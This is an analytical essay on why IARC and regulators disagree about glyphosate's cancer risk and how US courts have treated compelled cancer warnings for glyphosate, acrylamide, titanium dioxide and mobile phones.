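The trend test includes all 200 mice. The strongest possible trend is for all four tumours to fall in the group with the highest dose, and the probability of that is:

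(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.0036

The result narrowly misses significance on the first test and easily reaches it on the second. The trend test uses the data better because the two middle groups also provide information about how often these tumours occur with little glyphosate. The EPA's own 2005 guidelines treat significance on either test as enough to reject chance as the explanation. But the trend test cannot show whether the risk rises steadily with the dose or appears only at the highest one.

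The result of a 1983 mouse study was even more sensitive to such choices. Among males, in groups of about 50, rare kidney tumours appeared in none of the controls, none of the low-dose mice, one at the middle dose and three at the highest dose, which made up 3 per cent of their food. In 1985 the EPA tentatively classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen because of these tumours. Pathologists then re-examined the tissue and reported a tumour in one control mouse. An exact trend test gives a p-value of about 0.02 without that tumour and 0.065 with it. IARC's panel accepted the extra tumour but used an approximate version of the test, which gives 0.034. The result is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level unless the disputed tumour is counted and the exact test is used.

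Some scientists also object that IARC did not allow for the number of comparisons. If researchers check 20 organs in each sex, they make 40 comparisons, and at the 5 per cent level about two will look significant by chance. This is a serious objection to picking a few positive results out of a dozen studies, but it is weaker for rare tumours, which usually occur too seldom to produce a significant result by chance.

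Assessors can also compare a study's animals with historical controls, which are undosed animals from earlier experiments. IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), the full account of the evaluation, describes a rat study in which benign tumours of the pancreas appeared in 1 of 58 male controls. They appeared in 8 of 57 males at the lowest dose, 5 of 60 at the middle dose and 7 of 59 at the highest. The incidence at the lowest dose was significantly higher than in the controls, but there was no significant trend across doses.

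The laboratory's earlier control groups had tumour rates of 1.8 to 8.5 per cent. This study's controls had a rate of about 2 per cent, which may have been unusually low and so would exaggerate the effect of glyphosate. However, the rates at the lowest and highest doses, 14 and 12 per cent, were above the historical range. In this study the pairwise test gives cause for concern and the trend test does not, whereas the reverse was true in the mice. An assessor who chose the test after seeing the results could defend either conclusion about both studies.

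The statistician Christopher Portier later reanalysed the rodent experiments using trend tests and historical controls, and found the strongest evidence for several cancers, including haemangiosarcomas, kidney tumours and lymphomas in male mice of one strain. Regulators looked at many of the same tumours, and the EPA concluded that none of them resulted from the treatment. FactCheck.org reports that in 2022 the EU's chemicals agency acknowledged more kidney tumours in male mice at very high doses, but considered their relevance to people low because of the dose. The agency therefore took dose into account when judging hazard, which IARC's rules do not allow.

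### Company studies and commercial mixtures

Regulators had full reports of unpublished company experiments, but IARC's panel did not. For some of these experiments, including the rat study with the pancreatic tumours, the panel could use details that the EPA or an earlier FAO/WHO review had made public. For others it had only a review article with brief summaries and tables of tumours. The panel declined to evaluate four rat studies in that article because it did not have details such as survival rates and the reasons for choosing the doses. None of the four reported a significant increase in tumours, so including them would probably have weakened the case against glyphosate.

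But the panel also set aside a mouse study that suggested a cancer risk. According to IARC, malignant lymphoma occurred in 0, 1, 2 and 5 of 51 males as the dose rose, and the review reported a significant trend. The rule about public data therefore excluded evidence on both sides. It explains some of the disagreement, but regulators who had seen the full reports also had to decide how to interpret positive trends like this one.

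Farmers spray glyphosate in commercial weedkillers that also contain surfactants, detergent-like substances that help the chemical enter the plant. The EU's assessment of glyphosate mainly concerns the active ingredient, and member states assess the finished products. Studies of farmers always concern mixtures. If a surfactant caused lymphoma, a study linking weedkillers to lymphoma in farmers and a favourable verdict on pure glyphosate could both be correct.

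This cannot explain the disagreement over animals, because IARC based its "sufficient" grade on studies of pure glyphosate. It may explain more of the dispute about mechanisms. IARC considered experiments on commercial products as well as the pure chemical, and its sources included studies of eels, goldfish and tadpoles. The FAO/WHO committee concentrated on studies of mammals that had swallowed glyphosate. David Eastmond, a toxicologist who helped lead that part of the committee's work, told FactCheck.org that the evidence on DNA damage from oral exposure was "clearly pretty overwhelmingly negative".

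Studies of swallowed glyphosate are appropriate for assessing residues in bread, but people who spray weedkiller get much of their exposure through the skin. Human skin seems to absorb little of it, no more than 2 per cent of the dose in laboratory tests. Still, IARC notes that farmers who worked without rubber gloves had more glyphosate in their urine than those who wore them.

### The studies of farmers

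The largest human study is the Agricultural Health Study, which enrolled licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina in the 1990s. Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues published its main results on glyphosate in 2018. They followed 54,251 people, more than 80 per cent of whom had used glyphosate, and recorded 575 cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The heaviest users had a rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma 13 per cent lower than people who had never used glyphosate (95 per cent confidence interval from 36 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher). Acute myeloid leukaemia was more common among the heaviest users, but the difference was not statistically significant.

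Participants described their pesticide use before anyone knew who would get cancer. This is a major advantage over case–control studies, in which a patient looking for the cause of an illness may remember exposures that a healthy person has forgotten. Some case–control studies also failed to account for exposure to other pesticides.

The cohort study has weaknesses too. More than a third of the participants did not complete the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later pesticide use. Errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect. Follow-up also ended in 2012 or 2013, and American glyphosate use had risen from under 4,000 tonnes in 1987 to over 80,000 in 2007. A cancer that takes 20 years to develop after heavy use would often have appeared after follow-up ended.

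Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled the results of this study and five case–control studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. They found that the most exposed groups had a 41 per cent higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 75 per cent). If 20 in 1,000 unexposed people get this cancer in their lifetime, a 41 per cent increase would raise that to about 28 in 1,000.

Zhang and the EPA disagreed even though, as EPA (2020) notes, the agency had assessed the same six studies that the meta-analysis used. Zhang's team chose the highest exposure group from each study, reasoning that a real effect should be largest there, but in some of the case–control studies that group was everyone who had ever used glyphosate. The team took the Agricultural Health Study result that counted only exposure at least 20 years earlier, in which the heaviest users had a 12 per cent higher rate,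 although the difference was not significant. Allowing for a delay is reasonable for cancer, but it turned a slightly negative result into a slightly positive one. Most of the 41 per cent still comes from the case–control studies, which are more vulnerable to faulty memory.

The two results are closer than they first appear, because an increase of 13 to 20 per cent falls within both confidence intervals. They are not independent, however, since the meta-analysis includes the cohort study. The human evidence is compatible with no effect, or with a modest one among heavy users, so IARC's grade of "limited" still seems fair. The EPA likewise said in 2017 that it could not determine whether glyphosate was associated with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, so its overall descriptor, "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", is hard to defend on the human studies alone.

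### New studies and the EPA's reassessment

In June 2025 a team led by the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, published a study in which more than 1,000 rats received glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers in their drinking water, starting before birth. The doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the lowest equals the EU's acceptable daily intake. Environmental Health News' *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* reports higher rates of rare tumours, including leukaemia, even at the lowest dose. The same outlet's *Common pesticide causes multiple malignant tumors in rats* adds that in some cases the commercial products were more toxic than glyphosate alone.

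If the Ramazzini study is right, regulators have set their limit at a level that causes cancer in rats. Germany's BfR replied that earlier studies at far higher doses had found nothing similar. Those studies usually began with rats several weeks old, so exposure before birth could explain the difference. But the toxicologist Alan Boobis, who led the FAO/WHO review, told FactCheck.org that the Ramazzini team had counted tumours in an unconventional way and had been very reluctant to let outsiders examine its raw data and tissue slides. The 1983 mouse study shows how much re-examining slides can matter. Until others can check or repeat the Ramazzini work, it is a good reason for more research but, on its own, a weak basis for a warning.

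The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) began re-examining the older evidence after a request from the US health department in late 2025. In November 2026 it released three papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* quotes their conclusion that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", although the effects were "generally of small magnitude and not uniformly replicated across studies".

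*Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) goes too far in claiming that these findings mirror IARC's. The team originally planned to grade the evidence but dropped that step when it decided to write for journals, according to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) objects that the papers contain no new data and do not support much of a link. The first point is true but not decisive, because the dispute has always been largely about how to interpret the same experiments. For a law like Proposition 65, the missing grade may matter more than either reaction, because a review without a formal finding gives the state no basis for a listing.

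The EPA's position is unsettled. In June 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the human health part of the agency's 2020 interim decision on glyphosate, partly because the EPA had not followed its own cancer guidelines. The EPA withdrew the rest that September and, according to the Michigan Farm Bureau, promised to "revisit and better explain" its evaluation. It says the withdrawal does not mean its finding was wrong.

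In August 2026 the EPA published a list of the research it had found and invited the public to point out omissions. EPA (2026) gives late 2026 as the date for the new assessment, but Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reported in September that it was expected early in 2027. Mondaq's *EPA And HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership To Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) describes an agreement under which the health department will contribute research on commercial mixtures, surfactants and farm workers' exposure, though the EPA alone will still decide.

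### Accusations of bias

Each side accuses the other of letting money or loyalty determine its scientific conclusions. The best-documented case against the industry concerns a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that judged Roundup safe. The journal retracted it in late 2025 because an internal email from a Monsanto employee suggested that the company had ghostwritten it. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that Monsanto's role did not amount to authorship and that the paper's acknowledgements disclosed that role.

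The retraction should make readers more suspicious of industry reviews, but it barely weakens the EPA's case. The agency says on its glyphosate page that it does not rely directly on review articles and examines the individual studies itself. Manufacturers paid for many of those studies, which is a more serious concern. The same is true of most pesticides, because regulators require companies to test their own products. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting dishonest reporting where the full data are secret.

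Critics of IARC point to changes in its draft assessment of glyphosate. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, Reuters found ten places in the animal chapter where someone had deleted a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes tumors, or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not find out who made the changes. Panels are supposed to revise drafts as they argue, so the changes do not prove misconduct, but the suspicion is difficult to dispel because IARC keeps its drafts confidential.

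Reuters also reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired the panel, had known of unpublished results from the Agricultural Health Study that showed no link with lymphoma. IARC's rules prevented the panel from using them. Blair testified that the results would have made the "probably carcinogenic" classification less likely. However, they could not have changed IARC's rating of the animal evidence, which was enough for California to list glyphosate as a carcinogen.

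Several of the scientists have also worked for one side in court. Portier advised IARC's panel and later became a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. Zhang, who sat on the panel that reviewed the EPA's draft in 2016, has also testified for plaintiffs. There is now political pressure in both directions. In February 2026, President Trump issued an order promoting glyphosate production, while his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., worked on lawsuits against Monsanto and has long said that glyphosate causes cancer.

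These conflicts of interest are good reasons to check the work, but they do not show which side is right. Anyone can repeat the calculation for the four mice and get the same two probabilities. The disagreement would probably have persisted even if nobody involved had earned money from it, because competent scientists can differ about whether a trend at a very high dose is a sign of danger.

### What a warning law should decide beforehand

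The table below sets out the main choices and how much each one affects the verdict on glyphosate.

| Choice | IARC | Regulators | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which studies count | Public data only | Company reports too | Moderate, since the excluded studies pointed both ways |
| Pure chemical or mixture | Both | Mainly the pure chemical | Small for animals, possibly large for farmers |
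| Test for tumours | A significant trend can be enough | Want support from other results | Large |
| Historical controls | Considered, case by case | Often used to discount an increase | Moderate |
| Tumours at very high doses | Count | Carry little weight | Large |
| Hazard or realistic exposure | Hazard | Hazard in the EU, exposure for food residues | Explains the FAO/WHO verdict but not the EU's |
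| Cohort or case–control studies | Both, graded "limited" | More weight on the cohort | None for California's listing |

A warning law should first name the body whose verdict counts and state what happens if others disagree. Glyphosate needs a warning if one positive classification is enough, as in California, but not if a majority must agree. The majority's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each regulator had done its own research, because the regulators relied on many of the same company studies.

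The law should also specify whether tumours in animals are sufficient evidence without human cases, and whether to disregard tumours at doses above some limit. These decisions partly depend on how to weigh false alarms against missed hazards, and a legislature can make them openly. If it doesn't, toxicologists will make them case by case, after seeing which side each answer favours. For the same reason, the law could require its expert body to publish its choice of statistical tests and its rule for multiple comparisons before it opens the data.

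Drafters should specify whether the warning concerns the ingredient or the finished product. For a weedkiller, the product makes more sense because that is what the buyer sprays, but a product warning requires tests that companies have often not done. The law could also accept an unpublished company study only if the company releases the full results, including individual animal data and access to tissue slides. It could apply the same rule to academic teams such as the Ramazzini group. It should also set a date for reviewing each listing, so that a major new study can lead regulators to remove a warning as well as add one.

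## When US courts allow a compelled warning on disputed science

Even a law that settles all these scientific choices in advance can fail in a US court. The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. Since 2018, federal judges have relied on the First Amendment to block California's cancer warnings for glyphosate, for acrylamide in food and for two cosmetic ingredients. In June 2026, the Supreme Court relied on preemption instead when it threw out a Missouri jury's verdict that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on Roundup.

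### The tests for compelled speech

Judges first decide whether the speech is commercial, which roughly means speech that proposes or accompanies a sale. If a state forces people to speak about politics or religion, it must usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. Product labels are commercial speech, so a state can defend a compelled label under either of two easier tests.

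The more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under this test, a state may compel a seller to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what he sells. The disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial public interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

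A warning that is not purely factual and uncontroversial must pass intermediate scrutiny, the test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The warning must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The state has the burden of proof under both tests.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the Zauderer test harder to satisfy. California had required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, the Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court said it did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", but did not explain how old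 or how well supported such a warning must be.

### Five wordings for glyphosate

The leading decision on disputed science is *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Farm groups and Monsanto sued in 2017, shortly after OEHHA listed glyphosate. They argued that they had to either disparage their own products or defend expensive lawsuits, even if their products were below the safe harbor level. A district judge blocked the warning provisionally in February 2018 and permanently in June 2020, and the appeals court agreed by two votes to one.

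California kept offering new wordings as the case went on. The table lists them in order.

| Wording | Main content | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | Buyers do not know the special legal meaning of "known" |
| Option 1 | Glyphosate is "listed as causing cancer" under California law | Essentially the same message, which a link to a website could not cure |
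| Option 2 | IARC found a cancer hazard, while the EPA has "tentatively concluded" in a draft that there is none | Implied that the evidence was evenly balanced or favoured IARC |
| Option 3 | Glyphosate is "known to cause cancer" because of IARC's finding, with IARC's grades for animals and humans, but the EPA disagrees | Kept the word "known" and gave the two sides equal weight |
| OEHHA's 2022 warning | IARC chose "probably carcinogenic", the EPA chose "not likely", and other authorities agree with the EPA | Still conveyed that glyphosate is unsafe, and mentioned a "risk" that no agency had found |

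The majority accepted for the sake of argument that every sentence in Option 3 was true, but held that the warning was still not purely factual because a set of true sentences can leave a false impression. In 2019 the same court had approved a Berkeley notice about mobile phones after checking it sentence by sentence. One judge had objected that this missed the overall message, and the glyphosate majority adopted her approach.

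The majority then found the warning controversial in two ways. Scientists disagreed about glyphosate, with IARC "essentially alone" on one side, and the companies objected to a message they considered fundamentally at odds with their businesses.

The case against the early wordings is strong, because few shoppers would guess that "known" can refer to tumours in mice. The case against OEHHA's final wording is weaker. The majority thought it implied that the science was "essentially in equipoise", but the text contrasted IARC's view with that of the EPA and "other authorities", so a careful reader would conclude that most agencies disagreed with IARC. In April 2022 the EPA, which had rejected the standard warning as false and misleading, told OEHHA that it could approve a label with the new text.

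The majority's objection to the word "risk" has more substance. OEHHA's final text mentioned factors that affect "your potential risk", such as the length of exposure, although IARC had found only a hazard. OEHHA's safe harbor level could not establish a risk, because OEHHA had derived it by assuming that IARC was right about the hazard. Deleting the sentence about risk would probably not have saved the warning. The majority refused to send the case back for more evidence because no change of wording could remove "a deep scientific debate". A warning that described the debate more fully would therefore have been more accurate but no less controversial.

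All five wordings also failed intermediate scrutiny. California has a substantial interest in its residents' health, but the majority held that a warning does not directly advance that interest when only a small part of the scientific community recognises the hazard. The majority added that the state could publish its views on its website or run an advertising campaign. Those alternatives exist for every warning, and they are poor substitutes for a label, because few people check a government website before buying weedkiller. If judges always count them as a reason to reject a warning, almost any warning that fails the Zauderer test will also fail intermediate scrutiny.

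### Judge Schroeder's dissent

Judge Mary Schroeder would at least have sent OEHHA's final warning back to the district judge, who had never considered it. She wrote that its five sentences were accurate and that it no longer contained the word "known", which had troubled him most. She thought the majority had found the warning controversial because of the disagreement that the warning itself disclosed.

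She also objected to the use of *NIFLA*, a case about abortion, to decide what warning a state may require on weedkiller. Every product warning conflicts with the seller's aim of selling more, so this conflict cannot be what makes a warning controversial. The majority replied that the companies' disagreement counted because most of the authorities currently supported it. This is a reasonable answer for glyphosate, but it makes the outcome depend on the authorities' opinion and not on the companies' own.

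Schroeder's third objection was that the Ninth Circuit had struck down the EPA's finding on glyphosate in 2022 because substantial evidence did not support it. The majority thought this had little bearing on free speech, since the EPA had already reaffirmed its view and promised a better explanation. But the EPA was the most important agency on the companies' side, and its promise was weaker evidence than the explanation would have been. Even without the EPA, there would have been no consensus behind IARC, because regulators in other countries agreed with the EPA.

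### Acrylamide in food

Scientific opinion on acrylamide was more evenly divided. California listed it in 1990, when people knew it mainly as an industrial chemical. In 2002 researchers found that frying, roasting or baking potatoes, grain and coffee also produces it. OEHHA considered exempting such foods, partly because it feared that warnings would discourage people from eating food they need and that shoppers would tire of warnings. It did not adopt a general exemption.

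The California Chamber of Commerce sued in 2019 and won a provisional order against mandatory acrylamide warnings for food in 2021. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2022, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made it permanent on 2 May 2025 in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*.

By then OEHHA had changed the warning twice. The first revision replaced "known to the State of California to cause cancer" with "a probable human carcinogen". The second, which took effect in January 2025, let a company choose at least one of three agencies to quote. IARC had found acrylamide "probably carcinogenic to humans", the EPA "likely to be carcinogenic to humans", and the National Toxicology Program "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans. The company could add that acrylamide causes cancer in laboratory animals, or that a person's risk depends on how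 much of it they eat.

Three of the five bodies that California treats as authoritative on cancer had identified acrylamide as a carcinogenic hazard, and the warning repeated their conclusions accurately. The state also pointed out that the European Food Safety Authority considered acrylamide carcinogenic and damaging to DNA.

The Chamber relied on studies of people. Its epidemiologist, Loren Lipworth, had reviewed 62 of them and found no consistent evidence that acrylamide in food causes any type of cancer. The National Cancer Institute had reached a similar view, and the American Cancer Society thought acrylamide was unlikely to be linked to most common cancers. The Food and Drug Administration, another of California's five authoritative bodies, said in 2024 that it was "not clear exactly what risk acrylamide poses to humans".

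The state's experts replied that such studies can easily miss a real effect because cancers may take 30 years to appear, and people change their diets and can't report details such as how brown their toast was. Kurt Straif, a former head of IARC's Monographs programme, also thought some recent studies showed a link to cancer, including ovarian and breast cancer.

OEHHA's own figures help to explain why the studies of people might find nothing. Its safe harbor level for acrylamide is 0.2 micrograms a day, the dose at which it predicts one extra cancer per 100,000 people. Suppose someone eats 20 micrograms a day, or 100 times as much. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the prediction is:

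100 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 in 1,000

About 400 in 1,000 Americans get cancer at some point in their lives. A study would have to distinguish 400 cases from 401, using people's memories of what they ate. This would be easier if all the extra cases were of one rare cancer. Even so, the lack of a consistent link is compatible with both OEHHA's estimate and no risk at all.

The court ruled that the newest warning was misleading and controversial because a shopper would conclude that eating the food raises her own risk of cancer, which scientists had not established. The three agencies had found a hazard, but the court wanted a scientific consensus about risk. It also said California could not "have it both ways" by defending the text as a neutral report of what agencies had found while justifying the requirement by the need to warn people about cancer.

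California argued that the warning could not mislead anyone about risk, because the law requires it only on food above the safe harbor level. This is doubtful in practice, because companies often warn needlessly to avoid lawsuits, and enforcers sent 686 notices about acrylamide while the case was under way. The court made this point when it held that the Chamber's members could sue, but the same point also weakens the state's claim that the warning would be accurate.

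The state's appeal gives the Ninth Circuit an opportunity to decide whether three agencies' agreement on a hazard can ever be enough.

### Titanium dioxide in cosmetics

Another judge in the same federal district applied this reasoning to titanium dioxide, a white pigment whose EU cancer classification the EU's General Court annulled in 2022. California's 2011 listing covers only airborne particles small enough to breathe in, so in cosmetics it matters mainly for loose powders. The Personal Care Products Council, a trade association, argued that titanium dioxide in cosmetics is not known to cause cancer in people. The judge blocked new lawsuits over the pigment in cosmetics in June 2024 and made the order permanent in August 2025.

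The evidence for the titanium dioxide warning was weaker than for acrylamide, because it came mostly from rats whose lungs had filled with dust, and people who powder their faces breathe in far less. American and European courts both ruled against such a cancer warning. The European judges objected to a gap in an expert committee's reasoning, which the committee could try to fill. The American judges instead considered whether scientists agreed, so OEHHA could not solve its problem by explaining IARC's reasoning better.

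### How much agreement the courts require

None of these rulings defines "uncontroversial". The Ninth Circuit said in the glyphosate case that the word does not mean "unanimous", and the acrylamide court said that a warning does not require complete consensus. So a few dissenting scientists should not be enough to defeat a warning.

Agreement among several agencies is not enough either, if the acrylamide ruling is right. The Ninth Circuit came closest to a general standard when it remarked that a claim of serious harm to health is controversial "without a strong scientific consensus". The judges also want that consensus to be about the risk to people who use the product. Together these requirements set a threshold far above Proposition 65's own, which tumours in two animal species can meet. Warnings about tobacco smoke or asbestos would pass easily. Most warnings that rest on a Group 2A or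 2B classification could fail if challenged.

A court order covers only the chemical and products in the case. Hundreds of other substances remain on California's list with animal evidence no better than that for acrylamide, and companies must still warn about them. A chemical whose makers cannot afford a federal lawsuit may therefore carry a warning based on evidence that would not be enough for a richer industry's product.

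The courts have not explained how to measure a consensus. They have compared agencies' conclusions without always distinguishing "we found no risk" from "we don't know". In the glyphosate case, for instance, the majority wrote that the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society had concluded that acrylamide "was not carcinogenic". Their statements, as the acrylamide court later quoted them, were more cautious. The institute had found no consistent evidence of a link to cancer and wanted better studies. If judges count uncertainty as disagreement, they will find a controversy about almost any recently discovered hazard.

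The majority also cited a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children. The majority took the case to mean that a state may not regulate commercial speech on the basis of disputed evidence. The decision only weakly supports that reading, because the Supreme Court treated video games as fully protected expression and applied a much stricter test than the one for product labels.

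The Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether the government can ever compel an accurate but controversial statement if its reasons are strong enough. A state might argue that a terrible enough harm justifies a warning before scientists agree, but none of these cases involved such a harm.

### Whether companies can manufacture a controversy

Schroeder warned that this approach rewards companies for creating doubt. She cited *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book in which historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry and others paid for research that made settled questions look open. A company can avoid a warning by keeping enough scientists unsure whether its product is safe, which costs less than persuading them that it is.

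The majority replied in a footnote that this concern may have "some validity" but that nobody had shown the glyphosate controversy was artificial. The evidence mostly supports the majority on that point, because the disagreement over the mice with tumours would exist no matter who paid for the research. In the acrylamide case, the Chamber's toxicologist had received funding linked to the food industry, but that does not explain the National Cancer Institute's caution.

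The danger is greater for future cases, because the Ninth Circuit's test refers to disagreement by "reputable scientific sources" without requiring that they be independent of the company. Suppose that 40 laboratories have studied a solvent and 36 have found that it harms workers' kidneys. The manufacturer then funds 30 more studies, too small to detect the harm, and publishes the 28 that find nothing. There are now 36 positive results and 32 negative ones. A judge who counts studies will think scientists are divided, although they have learned almost nothing new about the solvent.

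Tobacco offers a partial test. In the 1950s cigarette companies could have found respectable scientists who doubted that smoking causes lung cancer. By 1964 the Royal College of Physicians in London and the US Surgeon General had both concluded that it does, and Congress required a warning in 1965. A court that counted only the published findings of independent public bodies would probably have allowed that warning, but one that also counted scientists paid by the industry might not have. Judges could therefore reduce the problem by ignoring disagreement from anyone with a financial stake. This would not help if a government agency changed its conclusion for political reasons, because judges would still regard the agency as independent.

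### Why federal law barred John Durnell's claim

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), which did not involve the First Amendment, began as a 2019 lawsuit in Missouri. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, sued Monsanto after developing non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury found that the label should have carried a cancer warning and awarded him $1.25 million. It applied the general duty of sellers to warn about the dangers of their products, as no Missouri statute or agency had required a cancer warning.

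The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Lower courts had disagreed about whether this protected Monsanto. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that it did.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the duty to warn that the jury applied is a state labelling requirement because it sets a standard for what a label must say. Both sides accepted this. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must find that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health and nothing false or misleading. Once the pesticide is registered, the manufacturer must use the approved label and cannot add a cancer warning without the agency's permission. Kavanaugh concluded that federal law required Monsanto to sell Roundup without the warning, and Missouri law penalised it for doing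 so.

Kavanaugh relied heavily on a 2008 case in which the Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks similar claims under state law. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court had let farmers sue over a weedkiller that damaged their peanuts. Kavanaugh distinguished that case on the ground that the EPA checks whether a pesticide is safe but not whether it works.

Durnell argued that this leaves people unprotected when new evidence appears after the EPA approves a label. Kavanaugh answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, that the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and that anyone can petition the agency and challenge its response in court. These safeguards are real, but they depend mainly on the EPA, whose judgement is in dispute, and they offer nothing to someone who is already ill.

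### Justice Jackson's dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disagreed with the majority about what counts as a federal requirement. Most of her argument concerns the text of the law, although News From The States summarised it as a complaint that the majority put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection.

FIFRA forbids companies from selling a "misbranded" pesticide, which includes one whose label lacks a necessary warning. Missouri imposes much the same duty, so in Jackson's view its requirement was neither additional to nor different from the federal one. She agreed that a state may not contradict a specific federal rule. For example, if EPA regulations require the word "CAUTION" for a chemical that moderately irritates the skin, a state cannot require "WARNING" instead. But she found no EPA regulation that specifies what a label must contain about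 cancer.

She relied most on a clause under which registration is not a defence to a charge of misbranding and is only "prima facie" evidence that a label complies. A label can therefore have the EPA's approval and still break the law. In 1999, for example, the EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak, and it later fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide.

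Kavanaugh replied that the clause applies only when the EPA enforces its own law, and that the government had told the Court it does not punish companies for using an approved label. The 1999 fine counts against that second point, but a leaking container is a different problem from a cancer warning that the EPA has considered and repeatedly decided not to require. The majority has the better argument about the purpose of the preemption clause. If each state's juries could decide which warnings are necessary, Monsanto might face a duty to warn in Missouri and none in Kansas, even though both juries would be applying the same general standard. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, argued at the hearing that a "single Missouri jury" should not second-guess the EPA, according to WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*.

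The ruling could end many of the tens of thousands of other Roundup cases, but its effect on other products is less clear. Kavanaugh cited similar clauses in several federal laws, which cover products such as meat, cosmetics and nonprescription drugs. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the decision as an application of FIFRA's own preemption clause. That reading seems right because the clauses differ in detail. For cosmetics and nonprescription drugs, for example, Congress preserved product liability claims and exempted older ballot initiatives such as Proposition 65.

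### Scientific agreement and federal authority

Monsanto won both glyphosate cases, but the two rulings' reasoning could lead to opposite results in other cases. In *Wheat Growers* the judges considered whether scientists agreed. In *Durnell* the majority noted that many foreign regulators shared the EPA's view, but its decision did not depend on whether that view was correct. The approved label blocked the claim even though a court had struck down the EPA's most recent finding on cancer.

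If every cancer agency in the world and the EPA's own scientists concluded that glyphosate causes lymphoma, the First Amendment objection to a warning would largely disappear. But until the EPA approved or required a new label, Missouri still could not penalise Monsanto for using the old one. The state could ban the product, because FIFRA leaves states free to regulate the sale and use of pesticides. It could perhaps require a sign in the shop, since the Ninth Circuit held in 1992 that such signs are not pesticide labelling.

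Suppose instead that the EPA concludes in its new assessment that glyphosate is "likely to be carcinogenic," while regulators in Europe, Canada and Japan still disagree. The EPA could order a cancer warning, and preemption would not prevent this because it limits only the states. But the First Amendment also limits the federal government. Monsanto could argue that the warning took one side in an unresolved scientific debate, and it might win under the reasoning in the acrylamide case.

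Congress could change the result in *Durnell* by amending FIFRA to allow state warnings. It could not remove the First Amendment limit by statute, so only the courts can lower how much scientific agreement a compelled warning requires.

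## Warnings on digital products: mobile phones and social media

Two Californian cities tried to warn people about radio waves from mobile phones several years before the glyphosate ruling. More recently, four states have passed laws requiring social media companies to warn users about harm to mental health. Companies have challenged all these measures under the First Amendment. Unlike makers of weedkiller, social media companies can also argue that their product consists largely of speech.

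### Phones in San Francisco and Berkeley

In May 2011 an IARC panel placed radiofrequency fields, the radiation that phones emit, in Group 2B, based on limited evidence from both people and animals. Much of the human evidence came from Interphone, a case–control study of brain tumours in 13 countries. Regular phone users had 19 per cent lower odds of glioma, a type of brain cancer, than other people. Phones are unlikely to protect the brain, so a flaw in how the researchers recruited participants probably explains this result. But the tenth of users with the most call time had 40 per cent higher odds (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 89 per cent). They had spent at least 1,640 hours on calls, which is about 27 minutes a day for ten years. Some patients may have overestimated their past use because they suspected that phones had caused their tumours.

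San Francisco passed a law in 2010 that would have made shops display how much radiation each phone emitted. After the industry's trade association sued, the city switched to a poster, stickers and a fact sheet with advice on reducing exposure. A district judge rejected the poster and stickers but allowed a revised fact sheet. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit blocked the fact sheet too. The judges noted that it contained the city's recommendations as well as facts, and that buyers might take it to mean San Francisco considered phones dangerous. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phones, considered those within its exposure limits safe. The city abandoned the law in 2013.

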